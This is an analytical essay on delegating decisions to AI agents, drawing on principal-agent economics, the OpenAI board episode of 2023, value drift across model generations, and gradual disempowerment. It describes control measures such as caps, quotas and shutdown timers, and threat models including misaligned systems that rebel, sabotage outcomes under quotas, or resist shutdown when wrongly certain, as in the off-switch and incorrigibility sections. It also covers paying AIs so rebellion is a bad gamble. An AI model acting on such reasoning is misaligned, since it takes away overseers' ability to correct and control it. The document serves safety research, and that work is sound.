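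An AI agent can become hard to replace even if it has no goal of staying in use. If it maintains a company's software for several years, engineers or another model might need months to understand its code. Customers also get attached to models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them complained.

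Shleifer and Vishny suggest that companies limit how much each division may invest, choose managers whose aims lead them to good investments, and offer them generous severance pay so they have less reason to protect their jobs. Severance pay would not affect an AI agent that doesn't mind dismissal. A company that relies on such an agent could instead check regularly whether its staff, or a model from another developer, can take over using only the records the agent has left.

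### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a clear right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, then offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat.

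The directors could have stood firm, but they might have ended up running a company with no staff. Altman's formal position did not protect him. He was hard to replace because so many people the company needed were ready to leave with him, as in the Spielberg example. An obedient agent would not necessarily have solved this, because an executive who accepts dismissal and asks everyone to stay can't make them do so.

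Much about the episode is still disputed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. If so, he was not an obedient agent, and the case involves more than a difference in judgement. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

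The employees' motives are unclear as well. Many expected to profit from a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some may have signed because their colleagues did, and others may have thought he was the best person for the job. The directors also gave staff and investors very little explanation. The board might have prevailed if it had explained its reasons and had a successor ready, so the case doesn't prove that he was impossible to dismiss.

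### How long a mistake stays reversible

Trying out an agent the overseer is unsure about is much safer if the overseer can take the work back. But taking it back tends to get harder as delegation continues, both because people lose skills and because more of the organisation comes to depend on the agent.

Suppose the nonprofit's board is planning ten years ahead, and an agent with the wrong priorities leaves the nonprofit $30,000 a year worse off than if its own staff did the work. Taking the work back would cost $20,000 at the start, plus $40,000 for each year of delegation, because experienced staff leave and the nonprofit builds its systems around the agent.

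| Years before the board finds out | Cost of keeping the agent until year ten | Cost of taking the work back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $240,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $210,000 | $140,000 |
| 4 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| 6 | $120,000 | $260,000 |

At 100 grant decisions a year, a board would need nearly eight years to collect the 780 or so decisions needed to detect a tilt of five percentage points. A board that discovers the problem after more than four years does best to live with it, so by the time it could detect this tilt, it would have no good reason to act.

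The board can find problems sooner by examining more of the agent's decisions each year, or it can slow the loss of the skills staff would need to take over. It could have staff keep handling a tenth of the applications, or run one district without the agent for a month every year. A month without the agent would show what staff had forgotten, which a written plan for taking over would not. These precautions are hardest to defend when the agent is doing well, because the board appears to be paying twice for the same work.

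The same problem makes it harder for AI systems to hand decisions back, which Nardo suggested they might do. A ministry that still has its building, budget and legal powers can't resume making decisions if nobody in it has made a difficult one for fifteen years.

### Agents that shape their successors

So far, we have assumed that the agent's values stay the same while its overseers change. But AI systems already do a good deal of the research at the companies that build them, so each generation can influence how the next one learns and what counts as good behaviour. Small differences in values could then build up from one generation to the next.

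In the model of spending on the towns, delegating is better than guessing when the agent's bias *b* is below 0.289. Suppose the original agent has no bias and each new generation's aims shift by 0.05. The table shows when delegation stops being worthwhile.

| How the bias changes | When it passes 0.289 |
|---|---|
| Every shift goes in the same direction | Generation 6 |
| The same, but overseers first remove a tenth of the existing bias each time | Generation 9 |
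| The same, but overseers first remove a fifth | Never |
| 60% of shifts go in one direction | Generation 25, on average |
| Shifts go in either direction at random | Generation 36, on average |

Individual outcomes vary widely around the averages. With random shifts, the bias passes 0.289 by generation 28 in about half of cases and by generation 10 in about one in eight. The size of the shifts is invented, and nobody has measured how much the values of real AI systems change from one generation to the next. The changes could also be improvements if a well-matched agent helps correct its successor. The figures still show that partial correction can be enough, since removing a fifth of the bias each generation keeps it below 0.25 indefinitely.

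To remove any of the bias, though, overseers need a fixed standard to measure it against. If each generation judges the next by its own standards, the measured difference will always be 0.05, which corresponds to a loss of 0.0025. By generation 6, the true bias is 0.30 and the true loss is 0.09, which is 36 times the loss indicated by every test.

The overseer's standard for when to stop delegating may also loosen. A board that knows the right amount lies between $300,000 and $700,000 should stop delegating once the bias passes about 0.115, which happens at generation 3 if every shift goes the same way. If the board has meanwhile forgotten what it knew about the towns, the threshold rises to 0.289. It should then keep delegating until generation 6, but only because its own guesses have become worse.

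Language models may also be biased judges, since researchers who use them as graders have found that they tend to favour their own output. This doesn't necessarily mean that their values differ from people's, as they may just prefer a familiar style. A model with this preference might also choose successors that resemble itself, which would slow the drift from one generation to the next. But the preference would also tend to preserve any existing bias, because the model would give lower marks to answers closer to what people wanted.

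Developers could guard against this by keeping a large set of decisions that people made before they relied on AI, and testing every generation against it. They could keep some cases secret so that no generation could train on them. But the set would slowly go out of date, and people would have to stay good enough at the work to add to it.

In some jobs, people can still set the standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard for employees.

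### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system seizing power. States, companies and other institutions have served people partly because voters, owners and customers made them, and partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It can also do only what enough officials are willing to carry out.

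If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and carried out every order, institutions would no longer have to serve people to get these things from them. Even if each system obeyed its institution and each institution followed its own rules, both could become less responsive to what people want. People's loss of influence in one area could also speed up its loss in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose the means to reverse this.

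States funded by oil instead of taxes are a partial comparison, because they depend less on their citizens. Many of them give their citizens little say, which fits the argument. But Norway remained democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. This suggests that needing people is one of several things that keep a government responsive.

Critics reply that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming. Shareholders, directors and voters could ask them what would happen under a proposed way of running a company or a state, and reject it if the answer was that they would lose all influence. Each person would only have to protect their own power, so they wouldn't have to coordinate or care about humanity. On this view, it doesn't matter much if AI systems make all of a company's decisions, so long as people still own the company and decide how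 to spend the profits.

Kulveit and his co-authors answer that this view overestimates how much control leaders have today. A prime minister or chief executive pursues some personal aims but mostly does what keeps the institution going, and gets status and money in return. Such a leader may hear a warning and be unable to act on it. An AI adviser might even tell a user that the government needs radical reform and then decline to help, because its rules forbid undermining the authorities.

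Some argue that competition can weaken human control. Suppose one group tells its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its human leaders must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down, the first group may win, and its own leaders may no longer be in charge of anything. Critics doubt that only one group would survive. They also doubt that the condition would slow a group down much, since owners can let an AI system act at full speed and still keep the right to its earnings.

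Both sides are reasoning about institutions that don't exist yet, and the historical evidence can support either. An AI adviser would help people who don't know they are losing control. It would do less for people like OpenAI's directors, who knew they wanted a different chief executive and still couldn't keep him out. But the power those directors lost went to other people, including the chief executive, the staff and the investors, as the critics would expect. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why humans as a whole would lose power, rather than some people losing it to others. Their explanation is that AI systems could replace staff like those who threatened to walk out.

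## Limits on what the agent may decide

An overseer who may later lose the skill or power to correct an agent can restrict its choices from the start. The nonprofit's board could cap its chief executive's spending, fix a total for each region, keep some decisions for itself, or have her authority expire on a set date. These limits must leave her enough freedom to use what she knows, because otherwise the board has little reason to delegate.

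### Capping the amount

In the model of spending on the towns, the right amount θ is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the chief executive always wants to spend *b* million dollars more than θ. Suppose the board lets her choose any amount up to 1 − *b* million dollars, which is $800,000 if *b* is 0.2.

When θ is below 1 − 2*b*, the cap doesn't affect her. She spends θ + *b*, and the board loses *b*². When θ is higher, she spends exactly the cap, so her error ranges evenly from *b* too much to *b* too little, and the average squared error is *b*²/3. These higher cases make up a share 2*b* of the total, so the board's expected loss is

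(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

| Bias *b* | Cap | Cases where the cap binds | Loss without a cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $900,000 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | $800,000 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | $700,000 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If the board guesses, it loses 0.083, so when the chief executive's bias is 0.3, delegation is worthwhile only with a cap. At a bias of 0.5, the cap equals the board's own guess, and the chief executive has no discretion.

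The cap binds only in the highest cases because the board can correct her there without losing much. If *b* is 0.2 and she wants more than $800,000, the right amount must be between $600,000 and $1 million. If the board knew only this, it would choose the middle of that range, $800,000. In lower cases, the board could stop her overspending only by forbidding amounts that would be right in other cases. The cap also never increases her error, which is at most *b* with or without it.

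*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) proves that no other fixed rule does better in this model, and credits the result to Bengt Holmström and later economists. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out more general conditions under which an overseer should let an agent choose freely within a single range, and found that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

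World trade rules use caps of this kind. Members of the World Trade Organization agree on maximum tariffs instead of exact ones, and many charge less than their maximum. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) explain this with a model in which each government privately knows how hard its own industries are lobbying for protection. Under fairly broad conditions, the best agreement is a simple cap that constrains governments only when lobbying is intense. This works better than letting governments exceed the cap if they complete burdensome paperwork. But governments would also charge less than the maximum if negotiators had set it too high, so tariffs below the maximum are weak evidence for the theory.

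The best limit depends on which cases are common. In an example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), *b* is 0.1 and the right amount is always either $400,000 or $900,000. If the board allows only those two amounts, the chief executive picks the right one every time. When the right amount is $400,000, she would like $500,000, but she picks $400,000 because it is closer than $900,000. Any cap low enough to stop her overspending in that case would leave her short when the right amount is $900,000.

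A board that doesn't know how often each case arises may want to guard against the worst one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, show that no fixed limit does this better than full delegation when the bias *b* is at most 0.5. The board can do better by allowing a standard amount or anything in a higher range, with a gap between them, and drawing the ends of that range at random. A dean might similarly let a department offer a standard salary, or a much higher one to an exceptional candidate, but nothing in between. By their formula, this helps little when the bias is small. The worst-case loss falls from 0.040 to 0.039 at *b* = 0.2, and from 0.250 to 0.166 at *b* = 0.5.

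### Floors and limits on risk

A cap doesn't constrain an agent who wants to spend less than the board does. If the board thinks the chief executive is equally likely to want $200,000 too much or $200,000 too little, it should set a floor of $200,000 as well as a cap of $800,000. Adding the floor lowers the board's expected loss from about 0.035 to 0.029.

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, reach a similar conclusion about constitutions. Voters don't know which way a future politician will lean, so they do best to set both a floor and a cap on policy. They should narrow the permitted range when they are less sure of the politician's leanings and widen it when they are less sure of future circumstances.

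The same tools apply to risk. The nonprofit's board wanted half of its $10 million reserve in the risky project, while the boldest agent would have invested 150%. That agent's plan is as bad as losing $450,000 a year, but with a cap of 50% it is worth $150,000 a year. The cap doesn't affect the most cautious agent, which invests 17% and would need a floor of 50% to match the board's choice. But if the board sets both the cap and the floor at 50%, it has made the decision itself, which makes sense only if it already knows what the project will return.

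Suppose instead that the project's extra return is equally likely to be 6 or 2 percentage points in any year, and only the agent can tell which. The board, whose relative risk aversion γ is 3, would like to invest 50% in good years and 17% in poor ones. Investing this way would be worth about $83,000 a year on average.

| Arrangement | Share in good years | Share in poor years | Average yearly worth to the board |
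|---|---|---|---|
| Board always invests the same share | 33% | 33% | $67,000 |
| Fairly bold agent (γ = 2), no limit | 75% | 25% | $62,500 |
| Fairly bold agent, capped at 50% | 50% | 25% | $81,000 |
| Very bold agent (γ = 1), capped at 50% | 50% | 50% | $50,000 |
| Cautious agent (γ = 6), no limit | 25% | 8% | $62,500 |
| Cautious agent, floor of 17% | 25% | 17% | $65,000 |

The cap makes the fairly bold agent nearly as good as one that shares the board's attitude to risk. The very bold agent invests as much as the cap allows every year, so its knowledge is wasted and the board would do better to invest 33% itself.

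The floor on investment helps much less, because the cautious agent underinvests most in good years. A floor high enough to correct that would force the agent to invest too much in poor years, even though it knows it should invest less. An overseer may therefore gain more by changing a cautious agent's attitude to risk than by setting a floor.

### Fixing the total

Limits work better when they cover many decisions at once. Suppose the chief executive sets the spending at 100 sites, each as uncertain as before, and the board fixes the total at $50 million, an average of $500,000 per site. She would like to add $100,000 at every site, but the total doesn't allow it. Her best plan is to keep the differences between sites that the board would want, and raise or lower spending at every site by the same amount to fit the total. Because her bias is the same at every site, it no longer affects what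 she does.

The expected loss over all 100 sites is then 0.083, and it comes entirely from the board's error about the total. With no limit, the loss would be 1.0, and with a separate cap on each site it would be about 0.87. If her bias were $300,000 per site, the loss with a fixed total would still be 0.083.

This works only if she favours all the sites equally. If she prefers towns to villages, she can meet the total by moving money from villages to towns, so the board needs a separate total for each. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies overseers who don't know an agent's preferences and want to guard against the worst ones. Frankel found that the best protection can be a budget, a quota or an instruction to rank the options. Under these limits, every type of agent he considered behaves as if it shared the overseer's preferences.

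An overseer can also make the agent's budget depend on what the agent chooses. Antić and Iaryczower argue in *Beyond Delegation* that when a policy's effect depends on its funding, a legislature should cut an agency's budget more sharply the further the agency moves policy toward its own preferences.

### When the agent may have opposite aims

The agents discussed so far want something close to what the overseer wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system is aligned or wants the worst possible result. The system decides which patients get a treatment that helps some of them and harms the rest. Each treated patient counts as +1 if helped and −1 if harmed, and each untreated patient counts as 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients.

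The designer sets how many patients in each group will get the treatment, and the AI system chooses which ones. A misaligned system obeys the quota but chooses the patients who would benefit least. This is the worst outcome the designer needs to worry about, because most agents that obey the quota but have different values would do less harm.

Here are two groups in which the system has all the information it could want.

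| Share the treatment helps | Best payoff per person without AI | Share treated with AI | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 80% | 0.6, by treating everyone | 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the second group, treatment would harm only 20 patients in 100. A misaligned system that has to treat 80 must therefore help at least 60, so the payoff is 60 − 20 = 40 per 100 patients, or 0.4 per patient. Without the quota, it could treat only the 20 it would harm, and the payoff would be −0.2 per patient.

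In both groups, the designer could lose exactly as much as they could gain, 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is true of any group when the system's information is unrestricted. A different quota can reduce both amounts but can't make the possible gain larger than the possible loss, so a designer who gives the worst case more weight than the best case shouldn't use the system at all.

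Limiting what the system knows improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. For example, the treatment might help 80 of 180 patients. Since that is fewer than half, the designer would treat nobody without AI. With full information and a quota of 80, an aligned system could produce a payoff of +80 and a misaligned one −80. The designer could instead set a quota of 30 and provide only information that cannot identify any group of patients whose chance of benefiting is below one in three. An aligned system may still find 30 patients who all benefit, for a payoff of +30. A misaligned one would have to help at least 10 of the 30, so the worst payoff is −10, a third the size of the possible gain.

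This limit is deliberately lopsided. When a treatment usually fails, the system may learn who is sure to benefit but not who is sure to be harmed. A good system is useful here for finding the few people to treat, and knowing exactly whom the treatment would harm mainly helps a bad system. When a treatment usually works, the designer would treat everyone by default and use the system to find people to leave out. The system should then be able to learn who would be harmed but not who is sure to benefit, because a bad system would deny those people treatment.

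The designer should rely on the system first in groups where the share of patients helped is closest to half, and give it up last there as the worst case gets more weight. Tighter limits on information make a misaligned system's choices more like random ones. In the 50% group, treating a random patient loses nothing on average, so the designer can keep using the system as long as the best case has any weight, though the gain becomes very small as the limits tighten. In the 80% group, leaving out a random patient loses 0.6 on average, while leaving out someone the treatment would harm gains 1. The ratio of possible gain to possible loss there can't exceed five to three, however tight the limits, so the designer should stop using the system in that group once the worst case has 62.5% of the weight. If a harm counted for more than a benefit, the dividing line would no longer be one half.

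In practice, the quota is much easier to impose than the limit on information. Enforcing the quota only requires counting the patients who got the treatment. To limit information, the designer has to know what the data could reveal to a system that may be better than the designer at finding patterns. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can find data with whatever limits the designer wants, but a hospital that hands over patients' full clinical notes can't be sure that the notes have any such limit.

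### Decisions the overseer keeps

The board may also reserve certain decisions for itself. Reviewing a grant that might waste $1,000 wasn't worth $200 of a board member's time. Suppose the sale of a clinic building is as likely to be a mistake as the grant, and a reviewer is as likely to notice, but the mistake would cost $200,000. Reviewing the sale would then save $5,000 on average.

It makes sense to reserve irreversible decisions for the overseer, because nobody can correct them once the overseer learns more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter limits on AI agents for actions such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email than for drafting an email. Decisions that are reversible one at a time can also add up to a result that is hard to reverse. The nonprofit can replace any one nurse the chief executive hires, but after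 five years of such hires it may have no staff who speak the mountain languages.

The telecommunications company One New Zealand had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, describes how the company divides decisions between agents and people. Agents can upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets, and they resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. Managers insisted that no customer should ever get a wrong price, and used this rule to decide which conversations need a person. Another agent recommends how to manage power across the network, but people decide because the choice means weighing reliability, cost and customers' experience against each other. Every agent has a named manager who answers for its results.

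The company's reason for reserving the power decisions is sound, since an agent's values matter most in trade-offs like these. However, the briefing relies on executives' statements and includes no test of whether the agents' recommendations favour cost over reliability. The people who approve those recommendations still depend on the agents to describe the options, just as the nonprofit's board depends on its chief executive.

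If overseers reserve only large decisions for themselves, they also leave out small ones that add up. An agent that may spend $20,000 at a time can spend $2 million in a hundred payments, even if it isn't trying to avoid the rule. A limit on each payment therefore needs a limit on total spending.

### Budgets and expiry dates for AI agents

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, combined several of these limits. Before a long task, the model and the user had to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which could list the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It asks for approval before it books anything.

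The model had to stay within the scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would produce much better results, it had to ask first. Any agents it passed work to had to follow the same limits. OpenAI also warned against a scope so narrow that users would get into the habit of approving everything. These were instructions to the model, so they don't show how reliably it followed them.

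Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the model had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope. With a timer, the agent no longer carries on by default if the overseer does nothing. Someone has to decide to continue, ideally while taking the work back is still worthwhile. In the earlier example of an agent with the wrong priorities, taking the work back stopped being worthwhile after four years, so a two-year timer would leave the board time to act.

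But an expiry date doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong priorities. At 100 decisions a year, the board could detect only a large bias in two years, so it may renew the agent's authority out of habit. The date can also weaken the board's bargaining position. If the clinics would have to close when the agent's authority ran out, the board would accept almost any terms to renew it, like the Oregon voters who faced a school closure. The board therefore needs staff or another agent ready to take over before the date arrives.

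### What a limit cannot measure

The board can cap only what it can count. It can limit spending in the towns, but not how much the chief executive's fondness for busy clinics affects her choice between two nurses. It could require that half the new nurses speak a mountain language, but she might then fill the quota with nurses who barely speak one, while sincerely believing that she has done what the board asked.

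The board also has to know roughly how she differs from it. Limits on town spending won't help if the disagreement is about which illnesses to treat first. If the board set limits to guard against every possible disagreement, she would have little left to decide.

Even a well-chosen limit stops the agent from using some of what she knows. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of $800,000, towns that need $1 million get $200,000 too little. The average loss is still lower than without a cap, but only if the board is right about the range of possible needs. If an epidemic raised the right amount to $2 million, the cap would leave the towns $1.2 million short, whereas an uncapped chief executive would overspend by $200,000. This problem is easier to handle if the agent is obedient, because the board can let her ask for more and trust her account of the need.

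Some of the knowledge lost by limiting an agent's discretion may be worth little. *Discretion in Hiring* studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers overrule its recommendations. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires on average, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. Some exceptions may still have been justified, so an outright ban could prevent some good decisions.

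Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, describes a limit that leaves the agent some discretion. Under certain conditions, a firm can do best by letting a manager hire anyone she likes, as long as the average test score of her hires is high enough. She can still hire a promising applicant with a low score if her other hires scored well enough to make up for it.

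## Choosing and training agents to match their overseers

Limiting what an agent may decide doesn't change its aims. The nonprofit's board could instead try to hire a chief executive who shares its aims or, if the agent is an AI system, try to pick or train one that does.

### Choosing an ally

Political scientists use the term *ally principle* for the obvious advice that an overseer should delegate to the agent whose aims are closest to its own, and give closer agents more discretion. In the model of spending on the towns, the principle follows directly because the board's loss from delegating is *b*², which falls as the chief executive's bias *b* shrinks.

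*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examines which standard results about delegation survive when the usual assumptions change. The ally principle, which says to delegate to the candidate whose aims are closest to your own, holds when candidates differ only in their aims, but they usually differ in other ways too. Suppose one candidate has a bias of $50,000 but makes random errors of about $200,000, while another has a bias of $150,000 and random errors of only $50,000. If loss is the square of the total error in millions of dollars, the board's expected loss is 0.043 with the first candidate and 0.025 with the second. The board should therefore hire the second, even though that candidate's aims are further from its own.

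Bendor and Meirowitz also considered the effort that expertise takes. Suppose the chief executive minds the work of finding the right amount as much as a loss of 0.09, and the board will spend $500,000 unless she does it. If she leaves the decision to the board, her expected loss is 1/12 + *b*², where *b* is her bias in millions of dollars. With a bias of $50,000, that loss is 0.086, so she doesn't do the work, and the board's own guess leaves it with an expected loss of 0.083. With a bias of $100,000, her loss would be 0.093, so she does the work, and the board loses only 0.010. The board therefore does better with the more biased candidate, because the closer ally is content with its guess.

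This second exception may matter less for AI systems, which may study a question just as hard no matter who makes the decision. A board can also compare several models by testing them on decisions it has already made. But it has to choose among the few models available, and each developer trains its model for many customers.

### An agent that asks because it is unsure

Even a close ally will sometimes be unsure what the board wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that this uncertainty can be useful. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

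Suppose an AI agent that runs the nonprofit's clinics is considering merging two village clinics into a larger one. The merger is worth +10 to the board if the board cares mainly about the quality of care, and −20 if it cares mainly about how far patients travel. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the board cares mainly about quality. Merging without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks, the board will approve the merger only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An agent that wants what the board wants will therefore ask, even without orders to.

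The agent has less reason to ask the board when it is surer of the answer or thinks the board is more likely to get it wrong. The last column of the table shows how often the board would have to be wrong for the agent to do better, by its own estimate, without asking.

| Agent's confidence that the merger is good | Value of merging unasked | Value of asking a board that never errs | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
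|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is 99% sure gains only 0.2 by asking, which may not justify waiting three months for the next board meeting. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking, so any chance that the board will make a mistake is a reason not to ask.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) objects that an agent can be certain because its designers made a mistake, not because it is well informed. Suppose they gave the agent a list of things the board might care about and left out travel. Every possibility on the list favours the merger, so the agent is sure the merger is right. If the board refuses, the agent can only conclude that the board has made a mistake. Carey showed that errors of this kind can remove an agent's incentive to obey a command to shut down. He argued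 for systems whose obedience requires less to be correct, such as one small component that engineers have checked rather than a description of everything people might want.

An obedient agent accepts the board's refusal whatever the agent believes, so Carey's worst case doesn't arise. But the board can refuse only what it hears about. If the agent has the authority to merge clinics and is wrongly certain of what the board wants, it will merge them without asking, and it won't have disobeyed an order. The game also assumes that the agent has no aims except the board's. If a chief executive prefers larger clinics for her own reasons, being unsure what the board prefers gives her no motive to ask.

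### Copying the user or offering a menu

An overseer also needs an agent that takes the right amount of risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares two ways to arrange this. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has a risk attitude fixed by its developer, and users choose from a few such tools, as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive pension funds.

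Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk depends partly on why that attitude matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's savings, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for having enough money, she has lost nothing, and an adviser with a better strategy would be free to use it. If she minds having risks taken with her savings, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer, which favours copying her attitude. Copying has limits in either case, since no developer should build a self-driving car that imitates an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Developers can also compromise, for instance by copying users only within a reasonable range.

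A proxy agent needs good evidence about its user, and the researchers doubt that developers can get enough of it. Economists usually measure people's attitudes to risk by offering them hypothetical gambles. The researchers advise against relying on this method, because people take fewer risks when real money is at stake and because different versions of the test rank the same people differently. A record of what someone did, such as her trades in an investment app, is better evidence, though it may not show which alternatives she considered. People remember their past decisions poorly and tend to flatter themselves. Averages for someone's sex or age group can provide a starting point, but using them involves stereotyping.

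A single question can measure people's risk tolerance surprisingly well. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, people rated their general willingness to take risks, and their answers predicted how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs. But a general rating misses differences between areas of life. The correlation between people's attitudes in areas such as health, driving and money was only about 0.5, so someone who takes risks when driving may be careful with money.

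The researchers therefore lean towards the menu. A user would rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the developer would match her with one of five profiles. A travel agent would get her to the airport six hours before an international flight under the most cautious profile, three hours before under the middle one, and one hour before under the boldest. The agent could then learn from her choices, but would apply what it learned about flights only to flights.

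A rough match can provide most of the benefit of a perfect one. Suppose a developer offers four profiles for the nonprofit's decision about how much of its reserve to put into a risky project, with a relative risk aversion γ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. An overseer whose own γ lies between 1 and 8 could get at least 83% of the benefit of a perfect match if she chose the right profile. The next more cautious profile would still give her at least 58%, but the next bolder one could leave her much worse off than keeping everything in bonds. When a developer can't tell which of two profiles suits a user, it should usually pick the more cautious one, unless inaction is itself dangerous.

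Developers may not need a separate model for each profile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one model that takes the desired level of risk as an input, so that users can change it at any time, even to levels not seen in training. Much of the earlier work it builds on aimed to prevent rare harmful answers, which is a different problem from choosing investments. Users would have to check that the setting worked in complicated decisions, since Liu and colleagues found that models matched their choices to a person's attitude to risk reasonably well in simple cases but less well in complex ones.

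### The agent's money and its employer's money

An agent may have a different attitude to risk when acting for someone else than when its own resources, such as money or computing time, are at stake. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers train AI systems to be extremely cautious about their own resources, as a safeguard in case a system turns out to have unintended aims and is tempted to rebel.

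The idea is to make rebellion a bad gamble. Suppose an AI system values its own wealth of *w* dollars by the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

Suppose an AI system's utility rises quickly over the first few hundred dollars and can never exceed 1, however rich it becomes. The system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose it also thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Its developer offers to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance the developer will keep the promise. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate, which is about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. A system that was indifferent to risk would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the developer completely.

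In general, if *p* is the chance the system gives to being paid and *q* is the chance it gives to a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

100 × ln[*p*/(*p* − *q*)]

dollars. With *p* at 90% and *q* at 50%, this is only $81. As *q* approaches *p*, it rises without limit, and no payment works for a system that thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive.

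Such a system would be a useless fund manager if it treated its employer's money the same way. Under the formula for the nonprofit's reserve, it would put about $150 of the $10 million into the risky project, but the board wants to put in $5 million. Forethought replies that employers already solve this problem with people. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own savings, so their bosses design bonuses that reward bolder trades with the fund's money.

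An employer who wants the system to be risk-neutral when it handles up to $1 million can set the system's pay so that its utility rises linearly with the result.

| Result for the employer | Pay to the AI system | The system's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $500,000 | $28.77 | 0.25 |
| $1 million | $69.31 | 0.50 |

The system earns more from the second half million than from the first, which exactly offsets its caution. It now values a certain $500,000 for its employer as highly as an even chance of $1 million or nothing. With a flat commission of $69.31 per million, it would always have chosen the certain result. An employer who dislikes risk could instead tie the system's utility to their own, which would make the system equally cautious.

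Forethought suggests a similar rule for training. Developers already score a system's work, and they could also pay it real money, in amounts that make its utility under the target formula rise in step with its score. Training for a higher score would then also train the system to treat money as the formula prescribes. This doesn't work on pass-or-fail tasks, because any system, whatever its attitude to risk, would maximise its chance of the higher payment.

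An obedient agent may not need a payment scheme, because the board can just tell it how much risk to take with the reserve. Payment is meant for agents that would otherwise follow their own interests, and it works only if the employer can measure the result.

### Objections to paying for good behaviour

Much important work is hard to measure. If an AI system researches how to make other AI systems safe, its employer may be unable to tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, and will pay the same for both. Forethought suggests examining a few parts of the work in depth, having a different AI system argue against it, or promising to pay later, once people can judge the work. In its example, doing the research honestly would end the system's chance of a successful rebellion. A promise of about $633 in five years would still be enough to persuade the system to do honest research, if it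 thought the promise had a 51% chance of being kept.

Delaying the reward suits questions whose answers will become clear later. It helps less with differences in values, such as whether to put the villages first, because the system would then be working for the judges' future approval and might get it by changing their minds.

Critics also worry that so much caution would crowd out good motives. An AI system that cared only about human welfare, and was as cautious about welfare as the formula makes it about money, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do enormous good because of a tiny risk of disaster. With money, a system that followed the formula would turn down a near-certain fortune of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000.

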